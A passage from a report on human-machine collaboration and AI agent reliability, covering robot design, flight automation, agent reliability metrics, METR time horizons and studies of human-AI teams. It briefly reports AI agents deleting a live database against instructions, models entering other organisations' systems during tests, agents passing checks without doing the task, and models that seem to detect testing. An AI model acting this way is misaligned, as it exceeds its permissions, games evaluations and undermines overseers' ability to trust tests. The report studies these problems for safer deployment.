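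Both experiments gave early results from simple tasks with people recruited at one university. Each also paired one person with one robot, and Hughes and Habli's comparison of team types (2026) gives a reason not to assume that the results hold for larger teams. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), which examines how people correct a robot, notes that legible motion can lead people to give more informative feedback, but that its more detailed effects on this feedback remain largely unexplored. If a robot learns from its user, a poor correction can make its next prediction worse.

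### Predicting, redirecting and sharing knowledge

*Mutual predictability* means that each side can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan its own. The surgeon needs to know when the clamp will arrive, and the robot's program has to predict when she will be ready for it. This is broader than predictable motion, which concerns only the path to a known goal.

Prediction sometimes fails, so each side also needs *directability*, a way to change what the other is doing. The surgeon can tell the robot to stop or to bring scissors, and the robot might ask her to move her hand because it is blocking the camera.

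*Common ground* is the relevant knowledge and assumptions the parties share, such as which step they have reached and which instruments are already in use. When the surgeon takes the clamp herself and the robot doesn't register it, they lose common ground. Displaying the robot's place in the list would help her notice, but only if she looks at the screen. People who work together constantly check their common ground, for instance by repeating an instruction aloud. They also tacitly agree to keep working together and to signal if they cannot continue, an agreement researchers call a Basic Compact.

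These aims can conflict. A robot that adapts to the surgeon gets better at predicting her, but its changing behaviour may make the robot harder for her to predict, as happened with some of the people building carts. A hospital could limit this problem by letting the robot adapt only between operations and telling the surgeon what has changed.

### Interdependence and levels of autonomy

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) propose *coactive design*, in which designers start from how people and machines depend on each other rather than from how autonomous the machine is. They mainly argue against a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed in 1978 while studying underwater robots. The scale runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts alone. The automation axis in Simmler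 and Frischknecht's taxonomy is a shorter scale of the same kind.

According to Johnson and colleagues, such a scale mixes two meanings of autonomy. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do the task without help, and self-directed if it is free from outside control. They describe a computer near the middle of the scale that can do every part of a task itself but acts only when a person asks it to. It is completely self-sufficient but not at all self-directed, so calling it semi-autonomous is of little use to a designer. How autonomous a machine is also depends on how one defines the task. A car that can drive itself around a test course is fully autonomous for that task, but not for buying groceries.

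A level also leaves out much of what the two sides need from each other. At level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which assumes the human is paying attention while the computer prepares to act. But Johnson and colleagues point out that the scheme's list of functions doesn't include stopping.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard interdependence, which the task requires, from soft interdependence, which is optional but helps. A handover involves hard interdependence because the robot cannot complete it unless the surgeon takes the instrument. Warning her that the next instrument will be late is an example of soft interdependence. The robot could complete the handover without the warning, but it lets her do something else while she waits. The researchers suggest that this optional support separates great teams from good ones, though they base this on their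 own observations.

Their method lists what each side needs from the other at every step. Applied to the instrument-handing robot, it might give the following table.

| Step | What the surgeon needs from the robot | What the robot needs from the surgeon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the instrument | The name of the next instrument, before the arm moves | A signal if she is leaving the usual order |
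| Moving the arm | A path she expects and a way to stop it | A hand held where the camera can detect it |
| Releasing the instrument | A sign that the gripper is about to open | A firm pull |
| Dealing with a problem | A warning that an instrument is missing | Confirmation that she has noticed the warning |

For designing a handover, the table is more useful than a level of autonomy, because two robots at the same level could differ in every row and a designer can turn each entry into a requirement. *Coactive Design* (2014), a later article by the same group, sorts such requirements into observability, predictability and directability.

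### Pilots and flight management systems

On an airliner, the pilots enter a route into the flight management system, which calculates how to fly it and can guide the aircraft along it. This is collaboration because the pilots and the system share a goal and the system follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Even so, studies of highly automated flight decks have found that pilots sometimes can't tell what the system is doing, why, or what it will do next.

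One source of confusion is that the same input can have different effects in different modes. Suppose a pilot turns a knob to 33. In one mode this means a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, and in another a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, the aircraft descends at about 880 feet per minute in the first mode, so the second descent is nearly four times as fast. The system follows its design in both cases, but a pilot who is mistaken about the mode will be surprised by a descent rate that the engineers could have predicted exactly.

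Automation can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot may keep the aircraft level by steering against the uneven lift. The crew notice nothing until the autopilot reaches its limit, and then have to take over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to control. An alarm at a fixed threshold could warn them, but it often goes off too early, so that crews learn to ignore it, or too late to be of use.

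*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends showing current data together with past values and the system's predictions. An autopilot display might show the crew how hard the autopilot has been steering over the past ten minutes and when it will reach its limit at the present rate, instead of only an "on" light. Jalaeian and colleagues drew this and thirteen other recommendations from 120 articles, and revised them after 8 practitioners, and then another 13, had used them to evaluate real designs. These evaluations tested whether designers could apply the advice, but not whether following it prevents accidents.

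### Testing the machine and its users

Because people have laid out everything a collaborating machine may do, testers can work from a list. For the instrument-handing robot, the list might contain six modes: waiting, fetching, offering, releasing, withdrawing and stopped. Testers need to check the switches between modes as well as each mode, since the robot may offer and withdraw correctly but fail to switch from "offering" to "withdrawing" when the surgeon says "no".

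A robot with *m* modes has *m* × (*m* − 1) possible direct transitions, which is 30 for this robot. Some should never happen, such as going from "fetching" straight to "releasing" while the arm is above the patient. Testers should try to trigger these too.

The robot's place in the list also affects what it does. With 12 instruments, there are 72 combinations of mode and place. A tester who always follows the usual order would never see what the robot does when the surgeon takes the clamp herself. The hospital also needs to repeat the tests that depend on sensors, because a camera that detects an open hand once may miss it one time in fifty. The rule of three gives the number of trials without a failure needed to support a given limit on the failure rate.

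These tests would not have helped the pilot who was mistaken about the mode. To catch this kind of mistake, the hospital has to test the users as well. It can pause a simulated operation at different moments and ask the surgeon or a nurse what the robot will do next and what would make it do something else. Testers can look up the correct answers because the designers specified the robot's behaviour.

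Testers should also ask nurses how sure they are of their predictions. A nurse who says she doesn't know what the robot will do is likely to watch it, while one who is confidently wrong may put her hand in its way. Testing more nurses is more useful than asking each one more questions, because a nurse who has misunderstood a mode will probably get every question about it wrong. Even if 20 nurses all predict a transition correctly, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the share of nurses who would get it wrong is about 14 per cent.

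The hospital should measure directability in the same sessions by timing how long the arm takes in each mode to stop after someone says "no". If users keep making the same wrong prediction, more training may help, but the designers can also change the display or simplify the robot. Removing one of the six modes would reduce the possible transitions from 30 to 20, leaving fewer for testers to try and nurses to remember.

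## Cooperation: a shared goal and behaviour no one laid out in advance

Engineers wrote the list of modes for the robot that hands over instruments, so they can test it by going through that list. In cooperation, people set the goal but cannot list everything the machine may do to reach it. Schmidt and Loidolt explore the possible consequences in a thought experiment about a rover called Co-OP.

### The rover and the dark route

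Scientists on Earth send Co-OP to a planet they know almost nothing about. It can drive, take samples, move stones out of its way, and measure its own energy level as well as temperature, humidity and light. Since the scientists can't tell it where to go or when to measure, its software learns from the data it collects, partly by trial and error.

Co-OP runs on solar power, so the scientists expect it to stay in the sun. Instead, it crosses flat ground in wavy lines, often through the shadow of a huge mountain. When they try to steer it into the sunlight, it sends a warning that the sunny route is not optimal. They let it continue. After months of analysing its data, they discover that the planet has energy fields nobody knew about. The shaded route had saved energy, and the sunny one would have drained the rover.

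The scientists' decision looks better now than it did when they made it. A rover with a faulty sensor might also have driven into the shadow and sent the same warning. To check for a fault, they could have driven Co-OP a short way through the sun and the same distance through the shade, then compared how much charge each drive used. This would have given them a reason to rely on the route before they understood why the shade was better.

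### New meaning without understanding

Schmidt and Loidolt use Co-OP to argue that a machine can help people make new sense of the world. They borrow the idea of *participatory sense-making*, in which two parties produce a meaning that neither produces alone. For example, a child hands her father an object and quickly takes it back when he hesitates. This may develop into a game of teasing that neither of them planned.

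The idea comes from enactivism, a view on which living beings make sense of the world by acting in it. Many enactivists deny that machines can take part, on the grounds that nothing matters to a machine. The philosophers Robin Zebrowski and Eli McGraw disagree, because they think taking part depends on developing new habits in response to a problem. A rover on unfamiliar ground must find a new way of moving, much as a person who has to eat with a giant fork must find a new way of eating. Zebrowski and McGraw conclude that robots could become genuinely social beings.

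Schmidt and Loidolt accept that machines could take part in sense-making, but not that this would make them social. They call the machine's part "blind". Co-OP's software adjusts the rover's route in response to energy readings without understanding energy fields. The scientists have to work out what the route means, but they could not do so without the rover's behaviour.

The rover helped to make meaning in a way that a telescope does not. A telescope also reveals things nobody expected, but astronomers decide where to point it and what it records. The scientists had not thought of looking for energy in the shade until the rover's odd solution to a problem drew their attention there.

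Schmidt and Loidolt say that this contribution to new meaning is the crucial difference between collaboration and cooperation. This test is stricter than their own definition, which their face-recognition program meets even though it returns names that people already knew. The definition is more useful for deciding how to check a machine, because a hidden method needs checking whether or not it leads to a discovery.

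### When nobody has fixed the criteria

Schmidt and Loidolt admit that people may have no criteria for reliability beforehand, and Co-OP also shows why. An engineer who had listed criteria for a sensible route would have included staying in the sun, and so would have counted the best route as a failure.

But the scientists did require from the start that the rover not run out of power, and they could apply that criterion to any route, however strange. They had no criterion for judging the method, but they did not need one because they could measure the result.

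Exploration is harder to judge because nobody knows what there is to find on the planet, so nobody can say in advance how many discoveries a good rover should make. The scientists can only assess each finding afterwards, for example by checking with another instrument whether the energy fields exist. The objective, quantitative assessment that Schmidt and Loidolt recommend is therefore possible for the rover's energy use, but only partly possible for exploration, the purpose of its mission.

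### Hidden methods and open-ended actions

Schmidt and Loidolt treat face recognition and Co-OP as the same form of interaction, but people fail to predict what each will do for different reasons. A face-recognition program is hard to predict because its method is hidden, though its set of possible outputs is fixed. Co-OP's method may be hidden too, but it is also hard to predict because nobody has fixed in advance what it will do with its abilities.

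Suppose a hospital uses face recognition at its staff entrance, and the program returns one of 500 names or "no match" for each photograph. Testers can measure its errors without knowing which patterns of pixels it uses. They photograph staff and strangers, compare each answer with the person's identity, and count how often the program admits the wrong person or turns away the right one. Light, masks and age can change a face in more ways than testers can try, so the result holds only for conditions like those in the test. But any mistake must appear in the program's answer, because that is its only output.

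Suppose the hospital gives an AI agent the job of rearranging a clinic's appointments when a doctor is ill. The agent can read calendars, change bookings and write to patients and staff. If it has 20 kinds of action and takes 10 steps, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences, not counting the different messages it could write. The main difficulty is that testers don't know where to look for mistakes. The number of sequences matters less, since there are even more possible photographs of a face. Testers may confirm that every patient has a new appointment but miss that the agent cancelled someone's scan to free a slot, or told one patient about another's illness.

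*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database against its instructions. We cannot predict such an action from a score for how often an assistant writes working code.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that open-ended agents leave people uncertain about more than the agent's next action. An agent's output can be fluent but poorly grounded, and its quality may depend on whether it suits the situation as well as whether it is true. A letter to a patient can contain the right date and still be needlessly alarming. What governs the agent may also change between uses, because developers update the model, add tools or let it store information about its users. This is a practical problem for a hospital, which may test an agent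 in May and be using a rather different one under the same name in June. Lou and colleagues propose this as a research framework and have not tested it.

Designers can make an open-ended agent easier to test by narrowing what it can do. If the appointment agent only proposes a new timetable, which a receptionist then enters, any mistake it makes must appear in the proposal. Testers still can't see how the agent made the timetable, but they are in almost the same position as the testers at the staff entrance. The drawback is that entering the timetable takes up the receptionist's time.

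### Four checks and what they miss

Testers should give an agent tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen. Otherwise, it may do well because the answers were in its training data or it can look them up online. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating new versions of a test automatically, for example by renaming the fields of a database or making some of the agent's tools fail. But someone still has to think of the kinds of change to make. For example, a hospital that builds its test from last year's absences will not learn how the agent copes when two doctors are ill and the booking system is down.

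New tasks also need correct answers. τ-bench, a published test in which agents deal with customers, originally included 50 airline tasks. Other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers or unclear instructions. A tester who uses such a task may mark a correct response as wrong.

Repeating a task several times shows whether a success was luck. If the agent finds a good timetable in three runs out of five, the hospital knows it can't count on the next run. Repetition doesn't expose a mistake the agent makes every time unless someone notices it in at least one run. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If an agent does something harmful once in every hundred runs, five runs have a 95 per cent chance of containing no sign of it.

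A result is sometimes much easier to check than the method behind it. A simple program can confirm in seconds that all 40 patients have a new appointment and that no doctor is booked with two of them at once, even if nobody could follow how the agent made the timetable. Checking the result is probably the most useful check for open-ended agents, because it works on solutions that nobody expected. The scientists could have used it on Co-OP's route.

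However, the program checks only what someone wrote into it. An agent can satisfy every written condition and still do the job badly, for example by giving a patient who can't walk an appointment on the far side of the city. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has people look for runs in which an agent passed without doing the task as intended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

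A hospital can also widen an agent's permissions step by step. The appointment agent might first propose changes, then make them once a receptionist approves, and later make routine changes alone. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a closed trial to real use, much as aircraft need certification before they carry passengers.

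Small steps limit the damage from a failure, but a good record at one step covers only what the agent could do at that step. Six months of sensible proposals are weak evidence of what it will do once it can delete bookings. The record may also make the agent look more reliable than it is if the receptionist corrected its mistakes without noting them, or approved its requests out of habit. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the hospital has a reason to go back a step.

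### Measuring an agent's reliability

Most published tests of agents report how often the agents succeed. Rabanser and colleagues argue that success rates leave out much of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They propose twelve measures of reliability in four groups.

| Group | What it concerns | Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves alike when it repeats a task | Success or failure, kinds of action, order of actions, use of time and money |
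| Robustness | Whether it copes with changed conditions | Success when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence indicates success | Match between confidence and success rate, ability to tell successes from failures, and a score combining the two |
| Safety | What happens when it breaks a rule | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of the violations |

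Consistency of outcome is measured by running each task several times and calculating the share of successful runs, *p*. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose two agents both succeed in 80 per cent of runs. One always completes eight of ten tasks and never completes the other two, so it scores 1. The other succeeds in four runs out of five on every task and scores 0.36. Once the hospital knows which two tasks the first agent fails at, it can give those tasks to a person. It can't do this for the second agent, because any run of any task may go wrong.

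The robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal conditions. If an agent succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks, but at only 60 per cent after someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning, it scores 0.75.

Rabanser and colleagues use "calibration" for the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, whereas in this report the word concerns a person's reliance. An agent that says it is 80 per cent sure after every task, and succeeds at 80 per cent of them, is perfectly calibrated in their sense. But its confidence doesn't help a receptionist decide which results to check. The agent would have to be more confident about its successes than its failures, and the measure of how well it tells the two apart captures this.

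The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are. An agent that breaks a rule in 10 per cent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.25 on a scale up to 1, scores 0.975. So does one that breaks a rule in 2.5 per cent of tasks but always with the highest severity. A hospital might accept the first and refuse the second, so it needs both figures. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters.

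The researchers applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests web search, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent did every task five times, and the researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

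Over those two years the models became much better at completing tasks, but their overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's more open-ended tasks may have more ways to fail, though they can't rule out other differences between the tests.

Agents made some progress that the overall score doesn't show. Recent models broke far fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their success rates. Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats. Many still did worse when a request was reworded, so an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" may not handle "end my plan" equally well. Agents that could solve a task often solved it on some runs but not others. They tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order, and smaller models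 were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, newer agents were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse.

Two tests are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. Each test was run with only one set of supporting software, and the AI model that judged rule violations may have made mistakes. How to combine the measures is also a matter of choice. Someone who uses an agent to suggest ideas may welcome a different approach on every run, but an auditor who has to trace each payment will not.

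Rabanser and colleagues also argue that the more independently an agent acts, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that completes 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work. If its output takes effect without review, one task in ten goes wrong without anyone knowing which.

### The length of task an agent can complete

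METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its best-known measure of an agent's ability is the 50 per cent *time horizon*, the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. This doesn't indicate how long the agent can work alone, and when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

To calculate it, METR pays professionals to do tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In its basic form, the predicted chance of success at a task that takes a person the time *t* is

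1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2025, the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

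The speed of growth is more certain than any single time horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3.

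A 27-hour horizon is impressive, but by definition the agent fails at half of tasks that long, so the horizon doesn't justify handing them over unchecked. At that failure rate, by the checking rule, a check that catches every failure is worthwhile whenever an uncaught failure costs more than twice as much as the check.

An agent with a long horizon should be much more reliable at short tasks. If *h* is 27 hours and, for illustration, *k* is 1, the formula gives a success rate of 80 per cent for tasks of 6 hours and 45 minutes, and 99 per cent for tasks of about 16 minutes. Even 99 per cent would be too low for some uses.

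These figures are estimates from a curve, however, not test results. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A hospital that wants to know how often an agent fails at 16-minute tasks has to test it on such tasks.

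Trying again helps only on tasks where an agent's results vary. METR found that an agent using GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, five attempts would solve about 66 per cent of the tasks, compared with 97 per cent if every attempt at every task had an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Even the extra solutions are of little use unless someone can recognise the successful attempt.

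Small failure rates also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each of 50 independent steps right 99 per cent of the time completes the whole task only about 61 per cent of the time. To complete it 99 per cent of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.98 per cent of the time. Real steps are rarely independent, since an agent may notice and repair a mistake, or base later steps on it. But the calculation fits an observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

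METR's tasks also have clearer instructions and a clearer standard of success than most work, and the people whose times METR records know as little about the background as a new employee would. The November report added tasks that require judgement, and models did less well on these. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

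AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A single overall success rate would mislead a researcher who wanted help with either kind of task.

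Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company figures with forecasts based on METR's horizons. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths forecast for the same models were 33 times those that OpenAI's agents could handle in the company's own work, and 41 times for Google. The forecasts are extrapolations, not METR's measurements, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses. But the gap is a good reason for a hospital to test an agent on the hospital's own work before relying on a published horizon.

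### Why a shared goal is not enough

When Schmidt and Loidolt say that a machine shares a goal with a person, they mean only that its behaviour tends towards that goal, not that it cares about the person or anything else she wants. A receptionist who rearranges appointments knows without being told that she shouldn't cancel a scan to make room. A machine doing her job may avoid this too, but sharing the goal of finding every patient an appointment doesn't guarantee that it will.

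High reliability scores don't guarantee that an agent shares the user's goal. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals the user didn't intend. For example, an agent that cancels scans to free slots on every run will score very well for consistency.

In 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' real computer systems while pursuing tasks set by testers. According to the UK AI Security Institute, some models also show signs of suspecting that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

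A hospital should therefore limit what an agent can access as well as what it is asked to do. If the appointment agent's login opens only the clinic's calendar, a bad plan can spoil the calendar but not the patients' records. The limit has to hold even when getting around it would help the agent reach its goal, so the hospital should have someone try to get around it before the agent starts work.

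## How people rely on machines in mixed teams

A hospital can test an agent and limit its access, but the benefit also depends on how staff use it. A receptionist may overrule the agent's good suggestions, or stop reading its suggestions and accept them all. Researchers have studied such behaviour in mixed teams, in which at least one person and one machine depend on each other's work. People usually do better with a machine than alone, but they are often poor at choosing between its answer and their own.

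### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well they did it together. Some experiments counted correct answers and others rated quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale, an effect size called Hedges' *g*:

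*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores.

They also made a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. If physicians' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). On the physicians' test, the combinations would score 6.4 points more than physicians alone but 2.3 points less than the better of physicians and AI.

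The second comparison varied a good deal with the task and with who was better at it.

| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two (*g*) |
| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19 |
| People did better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The AI did better than people alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 of the 370 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions probably is not.

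In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI suggested. If that person gets fewer answers right than the AI alone, she must have rejected its right answers more often than she corrected its wrong ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people an AI adviser that was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks.

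| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 88 per cent of the reviews and 95 per cent of the birds, so a person who always chose correctly between the two answers would reach these figures. The people identifying birds came close to 95 per cent. Those judging reviews would have been more accurate if they had accepted every AI suggestion.

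Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong about it. This is plausible, since someone who spots fake reviews barely better than chance has little basis for judging who is right when she disagrees with the AI. But spotting fake reviews differs from identifying birds in other ways too, and the experiments did not test this explanation directly.

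These averages aren't enough reason for a hospital to remove its physicians whenever a program scores higher. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors. The hospital also has to know whether the physicians or the program do better with its own patients, whereas the experiments could measure which did better on their tasks.

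### Whether the result holds for newer systems

Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. One might therefore have expected newer systems to do better.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. This time AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers.

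| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination against people alone (*g*) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two (*g*) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The pattern is the same. The loss looks larger than before, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task than when both worked on the whole task. This fits the earlier results, since a person who does her own part doesn't have to decide whose answer to use. But the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

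Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the new analysis come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. From the rest, an employer can learn that AI helped the staff, but not whether the staff improved on what the AI would have done alone. The agents that compiled the data may have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which often appear long after the experiment, so many of the systems were probably weaker than those people use now. Better AI would not necessarily remove the loss. In the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI fell furthest behind where the AI was stronger than the people. When an AI gives more right answers, a person with the final say can wrongly overrule more of them.

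### Learning when to follow the machine

Participants in these experiments may have relied on AI badly because they had no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people a single session with about 30 cases, no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants were told the correct answers.

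Feedback seems to matter most when the AI explains its advice. With explanations but no feedback, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both, they did better (*g* = 0.30), though the margin of error includes zero. An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing, and feedback can help people learn which explanations to believe.

None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so some other feature of the studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. They also point out that feedback helps less when it is late or unclear, as it often is in medicine. A physician may not learn for a year that she and the program both missed a tumour. A hospital could let her practise on old cases with known outcomes before she uses the program on patients.

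People may also do better if they can question the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two chatbots. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. The stronger chatbot, GPT-4o, scored 71 per cent alone, and people who used it gained 24 percentage points on average. The weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 39 per cent alone, yet people who used it gained 16 points.

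People improved even on questions that the chatbot could not answer alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers. Perhaps it supplied a useful step, or explaining the problem to it helped them think. But Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people also changed a right answer to a wrong one on about 9 per cent of questions with the stronger chatbot and 12 per cent with the weaker.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. Overall, those who saw the advice achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the improvement they would have made by always choosing the right source.

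The comparison suggests that conversation protects people from some bad advice, but the two experiments used different questions, participants and AI systems. A direct test would give everyone the same AI and the same questions, but let only half of them reply to the AI. People also always worked alone before the conversations, so practice might explain the gains, although results from another group of participants suggest it doesn't.

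People differed in how well they worked with AI, and this skill only partly overlapped with their ability to solve problems alone. Those who showed more attention in their messages to what the chatbot might know or misunderstand did better with its help, but not when working alone. A hospital's best diagnostician may therefore not be the person who will use a diagnostic program best.

A team can also combine human and machine judgements without asking anyone to decide whom to follow. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from people and AI were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI alone, because the two tended to make different errors. So when a physician with an AI adviser does worse than the AI alone, she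 may still be right in some cases where the AI is wrong, but be unable to tell which ones.

### Product development at Procter & Gamble

Advice experiments usually last an hour and involve tasks participants have no stake in. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) instead studied employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The published version covers 791 people. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Those with AI first had an hour of training in using it.

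Experts rated each idea's quality from 1 to 10 without knowing how it came about. The table gives the average improvement over one person working without AI, in standard deviations.

| Who worked on the idea | Ideas submitted | Improvement in quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person without AI | 154 | Baseline |
| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 |

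One person with AI did at least about as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague barely changed average quality for someone who already had AI. The benefit of AI for pairs is less certain, since the difference between 0.24 without it and 0.39 with it could easily be due to chance.

The AI also led both researchers and commercial staff to produce more balanced proposals. Without it, researchers tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones. It seemed to help mainly by improving the ideas people had to choose from, rather than how well they chose.

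*The Cybernetic Teammate* concludes that AI can take over some of the functions of a human teammate. Its results support this for quality and range of expertise, at least in a one-day task. They are weaker evidence about how well people relied on the AI. Nobody submitted the AI's unedited ideas for rating, so we can't know whether the employees improved them or made them worse.

Employees who used AI reported more enthusiasm and less frustration than those who worked alone without it. A manager might reasonably value this for its own sake, but people can enjoy working with a tool even when it gives them poor ideas.

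### Making advertisements with an agent

At Procter & Gamble, employees asked the AI for help and wrote the proposal themselves. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested an agent that could work on the output directly. They recruited 2,234 people online and paired each with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could write text, choose or generate images and send messages on a shared screen, but only people could submit the finished advertisement. Participants did not learn until afterwards whether their partner was a person or a machine.

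In Ju and Aral's study, people who worked with an agent made 50 per cent more advertisements per worker than people in human pairs, but fewer per team. If two people working together make 4 advertisements each, they make 8 in total, while one person with an agent makes 6. The agent saves labour, but an employer with two people available may still get more advertisements by pairing them than by giving one of them an agent. No participants worked alone, so Ju and Aral could not measure how much either kind of partner helped.

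Independent raters preferred the advertisement text from teams with an agent, but the images from human pairs. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them about 5 million times, the two groups' advertisements performed similarly overall.

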